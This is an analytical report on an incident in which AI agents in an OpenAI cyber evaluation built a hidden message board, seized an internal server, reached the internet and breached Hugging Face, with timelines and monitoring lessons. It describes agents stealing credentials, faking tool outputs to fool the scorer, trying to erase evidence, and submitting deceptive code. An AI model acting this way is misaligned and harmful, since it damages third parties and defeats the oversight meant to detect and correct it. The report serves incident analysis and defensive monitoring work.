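The first message on the server dates from May 12, when an agent asked for a file missing from its training task. Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the server.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

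Heavy agent traffic continued for another week and made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

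According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. The clearest example is the June 27 alert. The tool fired and the responders understood much of what was happening, but the run was allowed to continue. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed that decision.

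The account of that decision comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response. They say the period they examined began on June 26, but virtually all their transcripts date from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13.

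### How the two companies made the connection

An agent first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last action Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after its security team had cut the agents' access. The agents therefore had access for up to 58 hours after that first extraction, mostly over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security telemetry, and says that a correlation between signals exposed the intrusion. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. As summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), this account is more critical and says that several tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but that nobody raised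 the alerts' severity or connected them while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late.

Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Failed attempts are normally a useful warning, but here there were so many that they hid the ones that worked.

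OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between July 5 and July 19, when the attack took place. On July 17, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

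An alert about its own research systems led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls inside those systems, which agents were also attacking. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have the credentials replaced, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the agents' account on the outside service, and these identifiers linked the two companies' records. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on July 21.

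The response on July 19 did not meet the timing condition. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

### Detection delays

Two other cases provide dates but little detail about monitoring. In the Australian Medicare portal case, the access happened on June 18, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the government was told on September 10. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed breaches that had occurred during its evaluations as far back as April. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest breach, but its date doesn't show when Anthropic noticed, so the table omits this case.

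| Event | Detection | Detecting party | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board, May 12 | A team observes it, around May 26 | OpenAI | About 2 weeks |
| Agents take over Artifactory, June 26 | Responders find the takeover, July 5 | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Agents begin attacking OpenAI's own systems, July 9 | Alert on identity-related calls, July 19 | OpenAI | 10 days |
| Agents extract data from Hugging Face, July 11 | Correlated signals, by July 13 | Hugging Face | At most 58 hours |
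| The same attack, as the work of OpenAI's agents | Matching credentials and accounts, July 20 | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's records | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal, June 18 | August | OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |

These delays don't give a reliable estimate of how long detection usually takes, because five of the six rows come from a single chain of events and all six come from incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Companies have little reason to publish an attack that monitoring stopped within minutes, and they can't publish one they haven't found. For the same reason, the table can't be used to estimate what share of attacks monitors stop.

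The July incident is also weak evidence about agents in ordinary products. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release.

### What the surviving records showed

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed them from the agent's own logs, on a code sandbox that the agent had used. Much of Hugging Face's best evidence therefore came from a machine on the attacker's side, and a more careful intruder might have wiped it.

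Reading that many actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used language models, which did in hours what would usually take days. The first models it tried, through commercial services, rejected its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face found the rest after decoding it.

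OpenAI's records contained the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face, which had records of only the actions, had described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes".

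Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face believed instead that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack in similar terms. A log of actions alone would fit either motive, since the agents would have searched the same datasets in both cases.

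The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Container resets had also erased parts of many transcripts. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

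At least 96 of the remaining transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to get the automated scorer to accept their solutions as honest. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed the steps that set them up. The investigators looked for subtler fakes and found none, but couldn't rule them out.

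OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That claim is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may be referring to other attempts or to a separate log.

The message board had a similar weakness as evidence. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator control of the systems hosting it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited entries, but they had no earlier copy to compare with it.

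Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third summarised how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

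### Four kinds of monitoring failure

An incident can go badly because no record exists, nobody examined the record, nobody acted on an alert, or the people affected found out too late. Each failure needs a different remedy, and there is evidence of the first three in the July incident.

Container resets erased parts of transcripts. This made the investigation harder, but nothing published shows that it delayed detection. Some agents tried to trigger resets to remove evidence from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they succeeded, though a successful reset could also have erased the evidence that it happened.

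The reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training is the best example of an unexamined record. OpenAI had long monitored such reasoning, but mainly in its internal coding agents, not in research workloads. After the attack, it reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the incident, and that in one of them the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task.

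In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. A baseline monitor that counted all such messages would have detected nothing unusual. The evaluation results were also a clue about where to look, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

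On June 27, responders investigated the alert but did not stop the run or make sure that the leaders in charge of incident response knew about the message board. According to noze, Hugging Face did not raise the severity of its own alerts, which is the same type of failure.

The Medicare case fits the fourth type. The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI became aware. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already found and ended the intrusion itself. The dates of the breaches and the disclosure alone are not enough to assign Anthropic's case to a type.

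### Changes to monitoring

After an intrusion that took place largely over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This is an obvious fix, but it only helps if the system rates the signal as severe.

OpenAI is making broader changes, some of which were unfinished when it published its report in August. It is setting a common baseline for monitoring identity, network and administrative activity across its research systems, and adding sensors on individual machines. It is also adding decoys that should trigger an alert when an agent touches them, and automated probes that test whether its controls still work. It has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

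OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity after an alert unless they can conclusively show, within 30 minutes of being notified, that the alert is false. Its reasoning monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

This rule would have changed the outcome on June 27, because the responders knew the alert was genuine. On July 19, a page at 12:03 would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, both alerts came from security tools, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule for its reasoning monitors. The new escalation plan will also cover security signals, but OpenAI was still defining the plan's triggers in August.

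OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents were openly discussing the message board in their reasoning from July 8. But OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim partly reflects how well the monitor finds a case its developers already knew about. OpenAI's report also gives no false positive rate for the monitor, and a severe false alarm would pause legitimate research if staff couldn't rule it out within 30 minutes.
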